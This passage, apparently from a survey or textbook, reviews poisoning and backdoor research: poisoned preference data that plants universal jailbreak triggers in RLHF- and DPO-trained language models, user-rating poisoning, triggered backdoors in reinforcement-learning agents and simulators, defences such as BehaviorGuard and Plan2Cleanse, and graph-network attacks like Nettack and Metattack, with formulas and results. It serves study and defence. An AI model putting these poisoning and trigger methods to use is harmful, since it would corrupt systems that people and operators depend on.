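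Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested such an attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They poisoned the human preference comparisons used to train the reward model, so that a secret word in the prompt made the finished model comply with harmful requests of any kind. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to impair the reward model when the word was present, but the backdoor survived reinforcement learning only when about 5% were poisoned.

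That second stage seems to give some protection, which a popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), removes. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2024), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues planted a backdoor in DPO-trained models by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues found in *PoisonBench* (2025) that larger models were not reliably more resistant to poisoned preferences. The effect of the attack grew roughly with the logarithm of the poisoned share, so even small shares mattered. An attacker may not need to be a labeller. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues studied models that learn from their users' upvotes and downvotes. A single user who could only write prompts and rate the answers inserted false facts and insecure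 coding habits into a model, and these then appeared in its answers to other people.

### Backdoors in agents

A backdoored agent behaves normally until it observes a trigger, such as the yellow sticker in the earlier driving example. In *TooBadRL* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues state the attacker's two aims as one problem. With $\tau$ for the function that adds the trigger to a state, $a^{\dagger}$ for the target action that the trigger should set off, $\pi'$ for the backdoored policy and $\pi^*$ for a normally trained one, the attacker solves

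$$\max_{\pi',\,\tau} \; \mathbb{E}_s\left[\pi'(a^{\dagger}|\tau(s))\right] \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}_s\left[\left|V^{\pi'}(s) - V^{\pi^*}(s)\right|\right] \le \epsilon$$

Papers therefore report two numbers. The success rate is how often the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present, and the clean return is the reward it earns when the trigger is absent. A high success rate is of little use to an attacker if a low clean return reveals the backdoor.

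This attack is harder to notice than ordinary reward poisoning. An operator who tests the agent will see a normal return, because the tests don't contain the trigger, but an agent that has learned a bad policy throughout will do badly as soon as someone measures its true reward.

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) introduced hidden triggers to deep reinforcement learning with TrojDRL. The attacker adds a small pattern to a fraction of the training observations and alters the corresponding rewards to favour the target action. A fixed bonus may be too small, though. If the target action loses 50 in later rewards, the agent won't learn to take it for a bonus of 1. In SleeperNets, by Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), the attacker waits until an episode is over and then sets the altered rewards according to what followed each altered observation. This can make the target action optimal in any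 task, but the attacker needs direct access to the victim's stored training data.

### A simulator that never touches the rewards

Many simulators only receive actions and return states, and the victim's own code computes the rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest developer of such a simulator can plant a backdoor in the agent without changing or even seeing the rewards.

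Their attack, Daze, exploits the fact that acting at random is a bad strategy in almost any useful task. The simulator occasionally shows the agent the trigger. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulation continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for a while. Suppose a state is worth 10 to an agent in control of its own actions and 6 to one that must first take random actions. When the trigger appears, the target action is then worth 10 and any other action is worth 6. The target action has the higher value in any task where acting at random does worse, however the victim calculates rewards.

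Rathbun and colleagues proved that an optimal policy for the altered simulator always takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears, and is also optimal for the original task. The proof assumes that random actions are never part of a good policy. The result applies to a perfect learner, but PPO agents came close to it in experiments. The table gives success rates in percent and clean returns, averaged over five training runs. Intersection is a simulated driving task for a small robot. Triggers appeared in 1% of training steps on the first two tasks and 0.3% on the two Atari games.

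| Task | Return without poisoning | Daze: success | Return | TrojDRL: success | Return | SleeperNets: success | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1736 | 92.4 | 1628 | 20.3 | 604 | 3.3 | 1511 |
| Hopper | 2085 | 94.1 | 2322 | 25.6 | 985 | 7.5 | 1932 |
| Intersection | 238 | 92.3 | 227 | 65.5 | 224 | 99.8 | 159 |
| Q*bert | 17,322 | 99.3 | 18,052 | 88.2 | 17,113 | 100 | 17,194 |
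| Breakout | 477 | 97.6 | 466 | 98.5 | 495 | 100 | 490 |

On the Atari games, Daze does about as well as attacks that control the rewards. Its large lead on HalfCheetah and Hopper is less informative because TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for discrete actions, and Rathbun's team had to adapt them to continuous ones. A better adaptation might close part of the gap. Clean returns under Daze are close to normal on all five tasks, and the higher return on Hopper is within the variation between runs.

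### Triggers on physical robots and edits after training

Rathbun and colleagues also moved their backdoored policies from simulation to two real robots. A Turtlebot normally let another robot pass at an intersection, but accelerated into it when the trigger was in view. A Fetch robot carrying a ball to a table turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. The Turtlebot measurements cover one run with the trigger and one without, so they show that the backdoor can still work on real hardware, but not how reliably.

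*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for a physical robot, a TurtleBot3 that navigated around obstacles with a camera and a laser range sensor. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. The patch changes only the camera image, and the range readings differ on every approach, so the policy never receives exactly the same triggered observation twice. The attack trains the backdoor on a varied family of patches instead of a single one. The table shows the results with PPO, where the clean score is the percentage of trials without the patch in which the robot reached its goal safely.

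| Attack | Success with the patch | Clean score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 91.1 |
| SleeperNets | 21.3 | 88.7 |
| TrojDRL | 34.5 | 85.6 |
| BadRL | 57.0 | 87.3 |
| Varied patches | 83.5 | 89.1 |
| The same method with one fixed patch | 43.4 | 86.0 |

BadRL is an earlier attack that poisons only the most influential training steps. The drop from 83.5% to 43.4% with a fixed patch supports the explanation about varying sensor readings, but Huang, Ye and colleagues don't state how many trials these percentages are based on. They also describe an attacker who can only insert images into a small share of the training data, but their method needs a more powerful one, because it adds its own objective to the victim's training.

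Some attackers don't need access to training. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025), Vyas, Caron and colleagues edit the weights of a trained policy, such as one that an attacker might download and re-upload under a similar name. The edits make a small part of the network respond to the trigger and stay inactive otherwise. Across six Atari games, the edited agents took the target action at least 99% of the time when the trigger was present and kept 85% to 100% of their normal performance when it was absent.

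The same paper describes a corrupted software library for storing an agent's experience during training. Retraining an agent with this library plants the backdoor again, even though retraining normally looks like a safe way to remove one.

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same attack on the same game. In tests by Rathbun's team, TrojDRL succeeded 98.5% of the time on Breakout and 88.2% on Q*bert, but in tests by Vyas's team it succeeded 26.9% and 32.9% of the time. Rathbun's team averaged the probability of the target action over triggered states, while Vyas's team counted actions during triggered episodes, and their training set-ups may also have differed. Whether a new attack appears to beat TrojDRL therefore depends a good deal on which team tested TrojDRL.

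### Suppressing a backdoor while the agent runs

Earlier defences tried to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the agent to ignore it. Two of them, SHINE and BIRD, repaired TrojDRL agents well in several studies but failed against Vyas and colleagues' edited policies. After treatment with SHINE, a TrojDRL agent scored 20.9 out of 21 on Pong with the trigger present, while an edited agent scored −20.4.

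Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, ignore the trigger and monitor the agent's action probabilities. From clean runs they record the average probability $\mu_k$ of each action $k$ and its standard deviation $\sigma_k$. At each later step, with current probabilities $p_k$, they compute a drift score:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

If an action's probability is usually 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and it rises to 0.7, that action alone adds 8 to the score. A step counts as suspicious if its score exceeds 95% of the scores from clean runs. After five suspicious steps in a row, BehaviorGuard starts replacing the agent's action half of the time with the most common action at the same point in the clean runs.

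The next table gives average scores on two Atari games with TrojDRL backdoors, and win rates (%) in two simulated humanoid contests, where the trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent.

| Task | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 404 | 571 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 653 | 952 | 783 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7 | 18.3 | 43.6 | 47.2 | 47.8 |
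| Sumo | 33.0 | 15.9 | 29.3 | 35.8 | 36.6 |

BehaviorGuard restored normal performance on all four tasks, though SHINE scored higher on the Atari games. Against attacks that keep the altered rewards within normal limits, BehaviorGuard recovered all of the lost performance, while SHINE recovered 72% and BIRD 64%. BehaviorGuard took 35 minutes to set up and run on the single-agent tasks, compared with almost seven hours for SHINE.

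These results depend on having clean runs for calibration. The replacement actions are also crude, because they depend on the time since the episode began and not on the state. That may be adequate for a game that unfolds in much the same way each time, but what a car usually does 40 seconds into a journey is a poor guide to what it should do now. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested attackers who train the backdoor to keep the drift score low. The results therefore show only that existing backdoors can be detected.

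### Searching for the trigger before deployment

A team that buys a policy may have neither its weights nor clean runs to compare it with. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) requires only running the policy in a simulator and observing its actions and rewards. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a look-ahead method like KataGo's, to find the sequence of opponent moves that lowers the agent's return most. The search mostly tries variations of the sequences that have lowered the return most so far.

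The table gives the percentage of searches that found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes. PolicyCleanse, an earlier method, trains an opponent by reinforcement learning to find the trigger. In the wireless task, a backdoored controller assigns phones to base stations.

| Victim | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid runner | 3.0 | 60.9 | 99.7 |
| Ant runner | 58.6 | 59.5 | 94.6 |
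| Wireless, trigger nearly always works | 1.3 | 94.9 | 93.6 |
| Wireless, trigger rarely works | 1.5 | 12.1 | 73.5 |

Plan2Cleanse has a large lead except where the trigger is easy to activate. It can still miss rare triggers, as it did in about a quarter of the searches in the last row. It also relies on the trigger lowering the agent's return. A backdoor that made a delivery robot take a detour past the attacker's house might reduce the reward so little that Plan2Cleanse would miss it, unless the defender counted such detours as failures.

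A damaging sequence doesn't prove that an agent has a backdoor, either. Gleave and colleagues found opponents that made normally trained humanoids fall over, though nobody had planted that weakness. When Chen and colleagues ran their search on clean agents, it reported no triggers, but a longer search on a clean, fragile agent might raise a false alarm.

Once the search has found a trigger, Plan2Cleanse checks for similar moves while the agent is in use. If it detects one, it simulates several alternatives to the agent's next action and chooses the best. This raised the humanoid's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, above the 47.0% of an agent with no backdoor. The ant's win rate reached only 31.3%, compared with 40.3% under PolicyCleanse, which retrains the agent. Replacing an action in these two tasks takes about 2,000 simulated steps. In the wireless task, the planning is much shorter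 and takes 26 milliseconds, which is fast enough for that system.

Chen and colleagues also tried to include SHINE in their comparison, but could not reproduce its published performance even after using its official code and corresponding with its first author. SHINE's strong scores in the BehaviorGuard tests may therefore depend on details of the set-up that other teams would struggle to match.

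Daze poses a problem for both 2026 defences. BehaviorGuard needs clean runs, which a team can't be sure of getting if its only simulator is malicious. Plan2Cleanse needs a simulator that reliably shows the consequences of each action. Rathbun and colleagues add that a dishonest developer could disguise the attack as domain randomisation, which also deliberately alters images and disturbs actions. They recommend in-house or open source simulators, whose code the victim can inspect for hidden behaviour, but warn that inspection can miss it.

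## Attacks that alter the links and features of a graph

An attacker needs access to an agent's rewards, simulator or code to corrupt its training. A graph network's data is often easier to alter, because ordinary users create it whenever they add a friend, post a review or send a payment. Node classifiers usually train on the same graph whose nodes they later classify, so one false link can affect both training and prediction.

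### Why one link can flip a label

Take a simplified network that scores each node by averaging over the node and its neighbours, where a positive score means the right class. A node and its two neighbours have values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, so the mean is 0.3 and the label is right. An attacker now links the node to another with a value of −1.0. The mean falls to

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 - 1.0}{4} = -0.025$$

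and the label flips. If the node had twenty neighbours and the same mean of 0.3, the new link would lower the mean only to $(21 \times 0.3 - 1.0)/22 \approx 0.24$, and the label would hold. The attacker would need seven such links to flip it.

A node's degree, the number of links it has, largely determines how many changes an attacker needs to make. Most nodes in real graphs have few links, so most are easy to attack.

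The new neighbour's degree matters too, because a GCN gives less weight to links between well-connected nodes. If the target has a degree of 4 after the attack, counting its self-link, a new neighbour with a degree of 4 gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{4 \times 4} = 0.25$, while one with a degree of 100 gets 0.05. Other things being equal, linking the target to a poorly connected node is more effective.

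### Why gradients only suggest a change

A gradient measures the effect of a slight change in an input, but a link is either present or absent. In the first example, the gradient at zero describes the effect of a link of almost no strength. Extending it to a full link predicts that the mean will fall by 0.43, but it falls by 0.325. The mismatch can be worse in a GCN. Zügner and colleagues compared gradients with the true changes in a model's loss and found that some had the wrong sign, so an attacker who followed them would lower the loss instead of raising it.

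Trying every combination of changes is not practical either. Cora-ML, a variant of the Cora citation network with 2,810 papers and 7,981 links, has about 3.9 million pairs of papers that an attacker could link or unlink, and there are almost 8 trillion ways to choose two of those pairs.

### Nettack: exact scores on a simpler model

Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues introduced in 2018, tries to get one chosen node misclassified. It works on a surrogate simple enough to compute the exact effect of each change:

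1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph.
2. Score every allowed change to a link or feature by its effect on the surrogate's prediction for the target.
3. Make the change with the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out, then let the victim train on the altered graph.

The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the non-linear function between its layers, so the two weight matrices merge into a single matrix $W$. With $\hat{A}$ for the normalised adjacency matrix, the surrogate's class scores are $\hat{A}^2 X W$. For a target $v$ with label $y$, Nettack maximises

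$$\max_{c \neq y} \left[\hat{A}^2 X W\right]_{v,c} - \left[\hat{A}^2 X W\right]_{v,y}$$

Nettack ranks candidate changes using the surrogate model's score for the best wrong class minus its score for the right class. The surrogate misclassifies the target node once this difference is positive. Suppose the difference starts at −2.0, the best available link would raise it to −0.7, and the best feature change would raise it to −1.6. Nettack adds the link and then rescores the remaining candidates, because the new link alters their effects. This greedy procedure is fast but can miss pairs of changes that do more harm together.

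Scoring takes little computation because $W$ stays fixed and only nodes within two links of the target affect its prediction. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each affected entry of $\hat{A}^2$ without recomputing the matrix. Feature changes need no such formula, because the scores are linear in $X$ and the gradient therefore gives the exact effect of a feature change on the lead of a given wrong class.

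Nettack also rejects changes that would look odd. For links, it fits a power law, $p(d) \propto d^{-\alpha}$, to the degrees in the original graph $G$, to those in the altered graph $G'$, and to both sets together. It then requires

$$\Lambda = 2\left[\ell(G) + \ell(G') - \ell(G, G')\right] < 0.004$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the degrees under the fitted curve. If the two graphs have similar degrees, one shared curve fits almost as well as two separate ones, and $\Lambda$ is close to zero. The threshold looks very strict, since two independent samples from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time. But the altered graph keeps nearly all of the original degrees, so it passes far more easily than an independent sample would.

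In Cora-ML, the features record which words appear in a paper's abstract. Nettack may delete any word but may add only words that fit with the ones already there. For a node with the set of words $S$, the test for a new word $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j} > \sigma$$

where $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ have appeared together somewhere in the data, and $d_j$ is the number of different words that have appeared with $j$. The threshold $\sigma$ is half the highest possible value. Take an abstract with two words, one of which has appeared with 100 other words and the other with 50. The highest possible value is $(0.01 + 0.02)/2 = 0.015$, so the threshold is 0.0075. A new word that has appeared only with the rarer companion scores 0.01 and passes, while one that has appeared only with the commoner companion scores 0.005 and fails. Without this test, the most frequent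 changes to papers on neural networks included the word "david". With it, they were words such as "probabilistic" and "bayesian".

Zügner and colleagues let the attacker make two more changes than the target node had links. After Nettack altered the Cora-ML graph, a retrained GCN classified 1% of the targets correctly, down from 90% before the attack. FGSM, adapted to make discrete changes, did almost as well there, at 3%. On a network of political blogs, however, FGSM left 41% of the targets correctly classified and Nettack left 6%, so Nettack's exact scores mattered more on that graph. Changes to links did more harm than changes to features, and *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) gives this same reason for concentrating on links.

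Even among targets with more than 100 links, only 5% of the predictions stayed correct. This is consistent with the averaging example, because the budget grew with the degree. A node with two links could receive four changes, while a node with 100 could receive 102.

### Metattack: differentiating through training

Nettack keeps its surrogate model's weights fixed after training on the clean graph, so it does not account for how its changes to the graph will affect training. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, which estimates this effect and is designed to lower accuracy across the whole graph.

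A toy model with one weight $\theta$ shows how removing a link can change a distant prediction through training. Its prediction for a training node is $\theta a$, where $a$ is 1 if a certain link exists and 0 if it doesn't, and the correct answer is 1. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ and takes one gradient step on the error $\frac{1}{2}(\theta a - 1)^2$ with a learning rate of 0.5, which gives $\theta = 0.5a$. The prediction for a test node far from the link is $\theta$, so removing the link before training lowers that prediction from 0.5 to 0. An attacker who treats $\theta$ as fixed would calculate that the removal has no effect on the test node.

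Metattack does the same calculation for a surrogate GCN trained for 100 steps. Each step updates the weights by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A)$$

so the final weights $\theta_T$ depend on the adjacency matrix $A$ through every step. The meta-gradient is the gradient of the attacker's loss after training, including this dependence:

$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}} = \nabla_A L_{\text{atk}}\left(\theta_T(A), A\right)$$

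The attacker wants to raise $L_{\text{atk}}$, the error on the unlabelled nodes, but doesn't know their labels. The strongest version of Metattack instead uses the labels that a surrogate predicts from the clean graph. It scores each pair of nodes by multiplying the meta-gradient by $1 - 2A_{uv}$, which reverses the sign for existing links because the attacker can only remove those. It then adds or removes the link between the pair with the highest score and retrains the surrogate from new random weights. Changing 5% of the links in Cora-ML takes about 400 rounds.

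With that budget, Metattack raised a GCN's error rate on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 24.5%. A version that took less computation, because it did not track how the model's weights change during training, raised it only to 17.2%. This suggests that the attack works because it tracks those changes. On CiteSeer, another citation network, changing 5% of the links was enough to make the GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that ignored links.

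In a further test, Zügner and Günnemann altered 25% of the links and tested weights trained on the clean and poisoned graphs on both graphs. Weights trained on the clean graph gave 85% accuracy on that graph and still gave 83% on the poisoned one. Weights trained on the poisoned graph gave only 52% on the clean graph. The attack therefore does most of its damage by changing the weights the network learns, and restoring the original links without retraining would not repair it.

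About 71% of Metattack's changes to Cora-ML added links between papers of different classes, and another 15% removed links within a class. That pattern can't fully explain the damage, because a baseline called DICE, which makes random changes of these two kinds and has access to all the true labels, raised the error only to 18.0%. Zügner and Günnemann left open what makes Metattack's chosen links so harmful.

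### Searching with fractional links

Nettack and Metattack choose changes one at a time, each based on the earlier ones. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) optimize all the changes together by allowing fractional links during the search. Each node pair $i$ gets a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the pair alone and 1 adds a missing link or removes an existing one. The attack runs PGD on these numbers with the limit $\sum_i s_i \le \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the budget.

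When a step takes the total over the budget, the attack subtracts the same amount from every number, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. For example, if the budget is 2 and the numbers are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the total is 2.3, so the attack subtracts 0.1 from each.

The attack uses the final numbers as probabilities to draw 20 random sets of whole changes. It discards the sets that exceed the budget and keeps the most harmful of the rest. In the example, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, so each draw has a 28% chance of flipping all three pairs and exceeding the budget.

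Changing 5% of the links this way raised the error rate of a GCN with fixed weights from 18.2% to 28.0% on Cora, while a greedy attack on the same weights raised it to 25.2%. For victims that retrain, Xu and colleagues alternate between updating the links and the weights. This attack did about as well as Metattack, but they warn that the retrained weights might have been poor even without an attack. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes the same relaxation for a single target node, where the search covers only that node's possible links.

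### Sampling blocks to reach large graphs

An attack that stores a number for every pair of nodes quickly runs out of memory as the graph grows. Attacking PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 nodes, already requires about 20 GB. For a graph of 111 million papers, a dense adjacency matrix alone would take up 49 petabytes.

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, avoid this with projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD). It relies on the fact that the solution can contain only a few changes:

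1. Draw a random block of node pairs and set their numbers to zero.
2. Take a gradient step on the pairs in the block and bring the total back within budget.
3. Keep the pairs whose numbers are above zero and replace the rest with new random pairs. If more than half are above zero, keep only the highest half.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs, refine the numbers and draw whole changes as Xu and colleagues do.

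PR-BCD's extra memory depends on the size of the block instead of the square of the number of nodes. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* ran PR-BCD on a graph of 169,000 papers with a block of one million pairs of papers, which is 0.007% of all the pairs. Over 200 rounds of sampling, the attack could have examined at most 1.4% of them. This can work because many different links are harmful, so the attacker doesn't have to find the best ones. The block size matters more on larger graphs, but more rounds can compensate for a small block. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) combines PR-BCD with differentiation through training to poison larger graphs.

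Geisler and colleagues also found that attacks on whole graphs had been wasting their budgets on nodes that the model already misclassified. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the right class. Pushing a node from $p = 0.01$ to $p = 0.001$ raises this loss by 2.3 but causes no new error. With two classes, pushing a node from 0.55 to 0.45 causes an error but adds only 0.2. They therefore used the hyperbolic tangent of the wrong class's lead over the right one. This loss changes fastest where the lead is near zero and levels off on both sides, so the attack uses its budget mainly on nodes close to the decision boundary. On common datasets, better losses could double an attack's strength.

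On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the links pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly what a neural network that ignores links achieves. Geisler and colleagues also used 11 GB of memory to attack PPRGo, a neural network built for very large graphs, on single nodes in the graph of 111 million papers. About 90% of these attacks succeeded when the number of link changes was limited to a quarter of the target node's number of links.

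### Choosing neighbours by their position

Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *GOttack*, noticed that several gradient-based attacks tend to choose nodes in similar positions. They count how often each node occupies each of 73 positions, called orbits, in connected patterns of up to five nodes. The chosen nodes most often occupy orbits 15 and 18. Both orbits are at the end of a chain-like pattern, three or four links from another end, so these nodes tend to lie at the edge of the graph.

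GOttack counts the orbits once for the whole graph. For each target, it limits the candidates to nodes whose two most frequent orbits are 15 and 18, then selects among them using a surrogate model like Nettack's. Alom and colleagues report that GOttack had the highest average misclassification rate over 155 tasks and took about 55% as long as the fastest competing method.

They argue that peripheral nodes work well because they are far from the target, and distant nodes usually belong to other classes. Another possible explanation is that peripheral nodes tend to have few links, and a GCN gives such neighbours more weight. The links that Metattack added tended only slightly to join distant nodes and nodes of low degree, so neither explanation seems complete. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple attack that chooses nodes by degree and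 features, without gradients. With one change per target, it succeeded about half as often as GOttack against a GCN on Cora.

Newer attacks give attackers more ways to tamper with a graph. BadGraph, from *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026), targets graphs whose nodes carry text, such as product descriptions, and aims to mislead both graph networks and language models. *PEANUT* (2026) connects injected nodes to the graph after a single query to the victim model, without training a surrogate model.

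### What counts as unnoticeable

A change that is small relative to the whole graph can still alter the correct answer. For example, an attacker can replace all three of a paper's citations with six changes (three deletions and three additions), which is few for the graph but removes all of the paper's original neighbours.

Keeping every node's degree the same doesn't guarantee that its correct label is unchanged. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, point out that an attacker can replace the links A–B and C–D with A–D and C–B, which leaves all four degrees unchanged. Repeating such swaps can rewire the entire graph without affecting its degree distribution. *Structack* (2021) adds a test of clustering, which measures how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other. That test would detect some rewiring, but it doesn't show whether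 any node's correct label has changed.

Gosch and colleagues studied this on artificial graphs, where they could compute the best possible classifier. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes of the same class were linked with a probability of 0.63%, and two of different classes with a probability of 0.15%, so a link was 4.2 times as likely within a class as between classes. If features are ignored, a node with three links to class 1 belongs to that class with odds of $4.2^3$, or about 74 to 1. Adding three links to class 2 makes the odds even, and adding a fourth makes class 2 more likely.

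The table gives the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changed when Gosch and colleagues added links to nodes in the other class. Each row covers one set of graphs, and the features become more informative from top to bottom.

| Accuracy from features alone | 1 link | 3 links | As many as the degree | Degree plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68.4% | 9.1 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 83.4% | 4.4 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
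| 92.6% | 1.9 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 99.3% | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

The last column uses the budget from the Nettack experiments. When features are weak, that budget is enough to change the correct answer for almost every node, so a model that kept its original prediction would be wrong. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. In one test with weak features, it accounted for 30.3% of a GCN's apparent robustness to links chosen to join nodes with similar features, and 11.4% of its apparent robustness to Nettack.

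The earlier attacks are still meaningful, because the same budgets also allow true adversarial examples, where the best classifier keeps its answer and the graph network changes its own. Under strong attacks, models also ranked in the same order whether or not Gosch and colleagues corrected for changed labels. The evidence from real graphs is less direct, because nobody knows the best possible classifier for them. On Cora-ML, the typical prediction for a paper with a single link stayed the same after more than ten links to another class were added. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness but could not confirm it.

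How much this matters depends on what the label means. If a paper's topic depends partly on which papers it cites, new citations may change its correct label. A fraudster who links to a hundred honest customers, however, is still a fraudster. In Gosch and colleagues' terms, the most likely class has changed, so even the best classifier of that graph would misclassify the fraudster. The operator then needs evidence that the fraudster can't fake, because a better graph network would not help.

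### Who could make such changes

Zügner and colleagues name spammers on social networks and fraudsters who manipulate reviews as likely attackers. A fraudster can usually add links from accounts they control, for instance by following other users, reviewing products or sending small payments. But they may need the other user's consent for a friendship, and they often can't erase a recorded payment. Most of the harmful changes in these experiments were additions, which suits such an attacker.

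A direct attack on one node is therefore the most realistic, especially when the fraudster wants to disguise their own account. A fraudster can also use a group of fake or hijacked accounts to disguise others. *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) finds a small set of "bad actor" nodes that can make a trained model misclassify almost any target when their links to it are flipped. Metattack's changes are harder to carry out because they connect nodes across the graph. An outsider would need control of many accounts, while an insider with access to the database could make the changes directly.

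Attackers also need to know something about the graph. Social connections, citations and cryptocurrency payments are often public, but the records of many banks and shops are not. Nettack still did significant damage to its targets when given only the 10% of Cora-ML nearest to them, though its indirect version needed about 75% of the graph. Attackers without a surrogate or gradients can register new accounts, or learn which changes work by trial and error.

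## Reinforcement learning used to attack graph networks

An attacker who plans several changes to a graph faces a sequence of decisions, because each change alters the effect of the next. Nettack's greedy search can miss changes that help only after later changes. A reinforcement learning agent can find them because its Q-values include the rewards that follow an action.

Reinforcement learning also suits an attacker who sees only the victim's predictions. Gradient-based attacks need the victim's weights or a surrogate model, and Jin and colleagues note that training a surrogate requires the labels of the training data, which an attacker may not have. A reinforcement learning agent needs only a reward, such as 1 if the victim's answer is wrong and −1 if it is right. But it must query the victim many times, because it learns by trial and error.

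### RL-S2V

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, introduced the first attack of this kind, RL-S2V. It adapts an earlier method for optimisation problems on graphs, according to *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024). To attack one node, RL-S2V treats the task as an MDP:

- The state is the graph as changed so far, together with the target node.
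- An action is a pair of nodes. If they share a link, the attacker removes it, and otherwise the attacker adds one.
- The reward is 0 until the attacker has made a fixed number of changes. It is then 1 if the victim misclassifies the target and −1 if it doesn't.

A graph the size of Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, far too many to score at every step. RL-S2V therefore chooses the two ends of a link one after the other, which means scoring 2,708 nodes twice. It uses two Q-functions, one for each choice:

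$$Q_1(s,u) = \max_v Q_2(s,u,v), \qquad Q_2(s,u,v) = r + \max_{u'} Q_1(s',u')$$

Here $s'$ is the graph after the change and $r$ is the reward. Suppose the attacker may make two changes, and the only way to fool the victim is to link node 4 to both node 9 and node 12. The first link brings no reward by itself, but $Q_2(s,4,9) = 1$ because the attacker can still add the second link. $Q_1(s,4)$ is therefore also 1, while $Q_1$ is −1 for a node outside this plan.

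RL-S2V computes these values with a graph network of its own, called structure2vec. Every node's representation $\mu_v$ starts at zero, and each round updates it from the node's features $x(v)$ and its neighbours' representations:

$$\mu_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{relu}\left(W_3\, x(v) + W_4 \sum_{u \in N(v)} \mu_u^{(k-1)}\right)$$

The relu function replaces negative numbers with zero. A small network then scores each candidate node from its representation and a summary of the area around the target. The same weights work on a graph of any size, so the attacker can train one Q-function on many graphs and use it on new ones.

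Dai and colleagues compared RL-S2V with random changes, an attack that follows the victim's gradients, and a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm keeps 100 candidate sets of changes, combines and mutates the most harmful ones, and repeats this ten times. In the first of two tasks, the victim counts the connected components (separate pieces) of a random graph, and the attacker must leave the true count unchanged. In the second, a GCN classifies nodes, and the attacker may delete one link within two steps of the target node. The table gives the victim's accuracy in percent. "Finance" is a network of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards from one day of online shopping.

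| Attack | What the attacker sees | Counting, 40–50 nodes | Citeseer | Cora | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.2 | 71.6 | 81.0 | 88.7 |
| Random | Nothing | 78.6 | 67.6 | 78.5 | 87.4 |
| Gradient | Whole model | 64.8 | 63.0 | 71.3 | 86.3 |
| Genetic | Confidence scores | 55.7 | 63.7 | 71.2 | 86.0 |
| RL-S2V | Labels only | 59.2 | 62.7 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| Every possible deletion | – | – | 62.5 | 70.7 | 85.2 |

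The counting column shows results for a victim with three rounds of message passing. Across all twelve combinations of graph size and number of rounds, the genetic algorithm did more damage than RL-S2V, usually by a few percentage points. It had more information because it could see the victim's confidence scores, which show whether a failed attempt came close. The gradient attack was weaker on most versions of this task, possibly because the victim pools all its nodes into one representation, which makes the gradients for different links similar.

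The node task is a poor test of reinforcement learning because the attacker makes only one deletion and so has no sequence to plan. Every attack except the random one also came within 1.2 points of the result from trying every possible deletion.

RL-S2V's main advantage was on a second set of test cases, where the attacker could not query the victim. It lowered accuracy on 150 new counting graphs from 97.3% to 60.0%, while random changes lowered it to 84.0%. On new Cora nodes it lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%, about half the drop that the best deletions could cause. The genetic algorithm can't be used under these conditions because it needs the victim's response to every candidate.

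### Moving links instead of adding or removing them

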